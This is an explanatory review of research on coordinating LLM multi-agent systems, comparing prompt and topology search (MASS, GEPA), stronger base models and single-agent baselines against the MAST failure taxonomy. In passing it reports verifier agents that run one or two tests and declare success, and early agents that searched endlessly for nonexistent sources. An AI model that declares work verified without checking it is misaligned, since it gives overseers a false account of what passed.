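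A new arrangement of agents often comes with more tool use or longer transcripts, so an apparent gain from better coordination may just come from more information. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) tried to remove part of this ambiguity by comparing five ways of coordinating agents while keeping the model (Claude Opus 4.6), the tools, the prompt template and the maximum length of each reply the same. The agents had no web search and estimated probabilities for 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market.

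Before the experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted how each arrangement would affect the forecasts' calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not. Three of the five predictions held, but no difference between any two of the five arrangements was statistically significant after a correction for the ten comparisons. With only 100 questions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Forecasting also requires few handovers between agents, so coordination might matter more in a long programming task like ChatDev's.

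## The case for better search, stronger models or a single agent

Other explanations also fit the case studies. The hand-written changes may have been poor, the models may have been too weak, or the tasks may not have needed more than one agent.

### Automatic search over prompts and topologies

Cemri and colleagues tried one set of rewritten prompts and one new topology on each system. These are a tiny sample of the possible designs, so the modest gains are weak evidence about what the best prompts and topology could achieve.

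In *Multi-Agent Design*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) automated the search. Their optimiser, MASS, needs 50 to 100 practice problems with known answers and a set of building blocks. One block runs several agents in parallel and takes the majority answer. In another, a critic comments on an answer and sends it back. In a third, agents read each other's answers and revise their own. For some tasks, the set also includes a summariser or a tool that runs code.

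1. MASS optimises the prompt of a single agent. It collects some of the agent's own correct answers as worked examples, has a language model write up to ten candidate instructions, and keeps the combination that scores best on the practice problems.
2. It adds each block separately, in its smallest form, and optimises the prompts inside it. It then calculates the block's influence, Iᵢ = (score with block i) / (score of the single agent).
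3. It converts the influences into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(Iᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(Iⱼ/t), and uses them to decide at random which blocks stay in the search. Zhou and colleagues set t to 0.05, which magnifies small differences. A block with an influence of 1.10 gets 2.7 times the probability of one with 1.05.
4. It draws ten topologies from the remaining blocks, with at most ten agents each, tests each one three times and keeps the best.
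5. It optimises all the prompts in that topology together, because the best instructions for one agent depend on what the others send it.

Zhou and colleagues tested MASS with Gemini 1.5 Pro on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, reading and programming. The table shows averages calculated from their scores on each benchmark, with gains computed before rounding.

| System | Average score | Gain |
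|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 63.5 | |
| Single agent with optimised prompt | 68.0 | 4.5 |
| Best block with optimised prompts | 74.2 | 6.2 |
| Best topology | 77.3 | 3.2 |
| Best topology with prompts optimised together | 78.8 | 1.5 |

Changing only the prompts produced about two fifths of the total gain, and searching over topologies produced about a fifth. The other two fifths came from adding a block and optimising its prompts at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each of those two changes contributed.

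The balance also varied a lot between tasks. On competition mathematics, the benchmark closest to MathChat's work, optimising one agent's prompt raised accuracy from 62.3% to 79.3%, about three quarters of the total gain. The final system was just nine parallel agents and a vote. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the optimised prompt lowered the score slightly, from 68.8% to 67.0%, and adding the best block then raised it to 80.3%. The final systems for all three programming benchmarks included the tool that runs code. Cemri and colleagues would count running code against tests as thorough verification, one of their structural strategies, so the programming results partly support their argument.

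MASS also suggests why a sensible-looking topology can disappoint. Most blocks did not help on a given task. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, only debate improved on the single agent, by about 3%. Poor prompts can also make a good topology perform badly. When Zhou and colleagues moved their prompt templates from Gemini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an unoptimised debate averaged 43.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 60.2% for a single agent, and scored zero on MBPP, a set of programming problems. The optimised system averaged 72.4%. The zero probably came from trouble with the format of the answers, which is a much smaller fault than bad organisation. A similar but milder problem might explain why MathChat's three-agent team helped with GPT-4o but not with GPT-4.

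In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) kept the topology fixed and searched only over prompts. Four of them, including the first-named author, Lakshya Agrawal, also co-wrote the MAST paper. GEPA runs a system on a few problems and gives a language model the trace, the score and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. That model works out what went wrong and rewrites one component's prompt. If the new version scores better on the same problems, it joins a pool of candidates.

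GEPA then picks the next candidate to improve from those that score best on at least one practice problem, even if their averages are low. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this method gained 12.4 points, while always refining the candidate with the best average gained 6.1. A developer who keeps patching the current version by hand is doing something like that narrower search.

GEPA raised the average score across six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2 with GPT-4.1 Mini and from 45.2 to 54.9 with Qwen3 8B. Reinforcement learning, which Cemri and colleagues list as a structural strategy, raised the Qwen3 8B average by only 3.7 points, although it used several times as many runs as GEPA. Reinforcement learning did better than GEPA on competition mathematics.

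These gains probably overstate what the same search would do for MathChat or ChatDev, because some of the starting prompts were very bare. More than two fifths of the total improvement with GPT-4.1 Mini came from HotpotQA, where one component started with a single line telling it to produce a query from a question and a summary. MathChat's original prompt already had detailed instructions and three strategies.

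Willison (2025), a software developer's blog post, quotes Anthropic's account of its research tool, a working product in which a lead agent sends several subagents to search the web in parallel. In early versions, agents started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and distracted each other with updates. Anthropic called prompt engineering its "primary lever" for correcting these problems. For example, the lead agent had to give each subagent an objective, an output format and clear limits to its task.

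Cemri and colleagues could fairly ask whether any of this would repair the failures in MAST. The Zhou and Agrawal teams measured scores but did not count failure modes. Most of their tasks have short answers that a program can check, and the agents exchange few messages, so they have fewer chances to withhold information or lose track of when to stop than in a long ChatDev run. Anthropic's early problems do resemble MAST failures, since endless searching looks like missing the termination conditions and distraction looks like task derailment. But the extracts give no failure counts from before and after the prompt changes.

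Search also needs a reliable score. MASS could check a mathematical answer automatically, and its search with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash cost about five dollars. A chess program is harder to score. The Berkeley group's own searches used the number of MAST failures as a substitute, but it was unreliable.

### Stronger base models

A better base model helped considerably in tests by Cemri and colleagues, although they doubted that better models would be enough. They ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on 100 programming tasks with each of two open models: CodeLlama-7b (small, from 2023) and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (larger, from 2024). The totals below are sums of their counts for the 14 failure modes.

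| Failures in 100 runs | CodeLlama-7b | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, all modes | 801 | 293 |
| MetaGPT, all modes | 580 | 213 |
| ChatDev, step repetition | 97 | 96 |
| MetaGPT, step repetition | 99 | 35 |
| ChatDev, unaware of termination conditions | 97 | 94 |
| MetaGPT, unaware of termination conditions | 76 | 3 |

The newer model had 63% fewer failures in both systems. By comparison, neither change to ChatDev in the case study cut its failures by as much as a fifth, and using MetaGPT instead of ChatDev cut them by just over a quarter with either open model. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of a newer model, because CodeLlama-7b was a very weak starting point. Cemri and colleagues give no success rates for these runs, so readers can't tell how many more programs worked.

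The best counterargument for redesign comes from the individual failure modes. With the stronger model, ChatDev still repeated steps and missed the termination conditions in nearly every run, and these two modes made up 65% of its remaining failures. In MetaGPT, both fell sharply. If the same model stops properly in one system but not in the other, the system is more likely to be the cause. But MetaGPT's premature terminations rose from 26 to 47 with the stronger model, so it had trouble with stopping too.

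An even better model may still have helped ChatDev. In 100 ChatDev runs with GPT-4o, system design issues came to 118 failures in total, so the two stubborn modes together made up at most 118, compared with 190 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. However, the GPT-4o runs also had 116 misalignment failures, against 34 with the Qwen model. It would be odd for the stronger model to be so much worse at coordinating with other agents, and the annotator may have labelled the two batches differently.

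Failure rates depend on the difficulty of the task as well as on the model. With AG2 and GPT-4o unchanged, Cemri and colleagues found 0.53 design failures per run on school mathematics and 1.19 on olympiad problems. Verification failures rose from 0.37 to 0.67, while misalignment fell slightly. A model working near its limit apparently makes more of the mistakes that count as design failures under MAST.

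Work on newer models supports both sides. Sebin and colleagues found that the number of failure modes per failed run differed twofold between models. But in May 2026, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* reported that even frontier models scored below 50% on a related set of fault-finding tasks.

Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, studied the same kind of work and used MAST to describe how agents lost control of it, for instance by abandoning plans or repeating tool calls. Gemini 3 Flash reached the right diagnosis in at least one of several runs in 89% of scenarios, but in all of its runs in only 51%. Failing to find the relevant evidence was a bigger problem than failing to use it. Changing the order of the investigation, without adding information, increased the share of scenarios diagnosed correctly in a majority of runs by 14% to 70%, depending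 on the model.

Jha and colleagues then moved control of the investigation from the language model to ordinary code, which chooses which infrastructure component to inspect, records the findings and decides when to stop. The model looks at one component at a time and judges whether it caused the fault, was affected by it or is healthy. If that judgement changes, the code has the model re-examine the neighbouring components. On a measure that rewards being right in most runs, the design's F1 score was on average seven times that of ordinary agents. Gemini 3 Flash was already right most of the time in 74% of scenarios, so weaker models presumably account for much of that average.

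This is good evidence that structure still matters with 2025 and 2026 models. But the baseline was a single agent, so the result supports putting more control into fixed code and doesn't show that a team of agents needs reorganising.

Impressive results rarely show what made a system succeed, because systems tend to differ in several ways at once. In the Berkeley group's test, the commercial agent Manus solved 60% of the ProgramDev tasks and ChatDev solved a third, but Manus's maker does not disclose the underlying model. Large teams of agents can now succeed at extremely hard problems. About 10,000 agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, Live Science reported in September 2026, but that case does not show how much of the success was due to the model and how much to the agents' organisation.

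### One agent instead of a team

A fair test of a team compares it with a single agent that has the same resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) describes such a test, which standardised the tools, prompts and amount of computation. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, agents under a central coordinator, agents that coordinate among themselves, and a hybrid. The experiments covered 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. More capable models did better on average under all five arrangements. A team's value depended on whether its coordination method suited the task, and a poor match made performance worse.

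In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison, reimplementing more than 20 published methods and giving them the same models, inputs and marking. They did not equalise the number of model calls, which should favour the teams. The table shows average accuracy on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, medicine and programming.

| Method | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
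|---|---|---|
| Single model call | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Single call with step-by-step prompt | 61.1 | 62.6 |
| Majority vote over repeated answers | 61.6 | 63.8 |
| Debate between agents | 62.4 | 63.6 |
| AutoGen | 53.8 | 57.6 |
| MAS-GPT | 63.6 | 63.4 |

MAS-GPT, in which a trained model designs a new team for each question, did best with the Llama model, but it beat the step-by-step prompt by only 2.5 points. With the Qwen model, a majority vote, which needs no roles or conversation, did best. Five of the ten more elaborate methods beat the step-by-step prompt with Llama, and four did with Qwen.

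With both models, AutoGen, the toolkit that became AG2, did worse than a single call. More than three quarters of the shortfall came from the two programming benchmarks. On competition mathematics, it matched the single call with Llama and scored one point lower with Qwen. The mathematics result fits the earlier observation that MathChat's baseline did about as well as GPT-4 alone on GSM-Plus, although MathChat is a different AutoGen system.

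Small differences like these depend heavily on how answers are graded. AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, scored 79.0% on competition mathematics when a language model graded its answers, but 25.6% when a text-matching rule did. Huang and colleagues found that the language model agreed with human graders more than 98% of the time, compared with 65% for the best text-matching rule.

Anthropic gives similar practical advice. *Building multi-agent systems* describes developers who spent months building elaborate teams of agents, then found that a better prompt for one agent worked equally well. The teams typically used three to ten times as many tokens, the chunks of text that providers charge for, as a single agent. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic recommends against this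 division of labour, which is close to ChatDev's, because each handover loses context. It prefers that the agent that writes a feature also write the tests.

Token use also limits how far a team can usefully grow. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. In larger teams, use per agent rose again and total use kept increasing. These figures cover only token use, so they don't show whether eight agents built better applications than one.

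Anthropic sees a clear advantage for teams in three situations: when irrelevant material would clutter one agent's context, when parts of the work can run in parallel, and when agents need different tools or expertise. Web research fits the first two well. In the account that Willison quotes, a team led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task, listing the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, divides easily by company. The comparison did not equalize token use, however. Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many.

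Separate checking is another exception. A verifier can run a program's tests without knowing how another agent wrote it, so little information is lost in the handover. Anthropic warns that such verifiers often run one or two tests and declare success, which is the incomplete verification that MAST describes. Anthropic's suggested remedies are mostly prompt instructions, such as an explicit order to run every test. It adds that newer lead agents increasingly manage without a separate verifier.

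Cemri and colleagues can accept much of this. They cite the small advantage of teams over single agents as a reason for their study, and a finding that badly matched coordination does harm is about organisation too. Replacing a team with one agent removes the handovers, but the single agents in the fault-finding studies still had trouble with stopping and checking. Whether ChatDev needed multiple agents is a separate question. The obvious baseline for its 32 programming tasks would have been a single GPT-4o agent with the same tools and number of model calls, but Cemri and colleagues report no such run.
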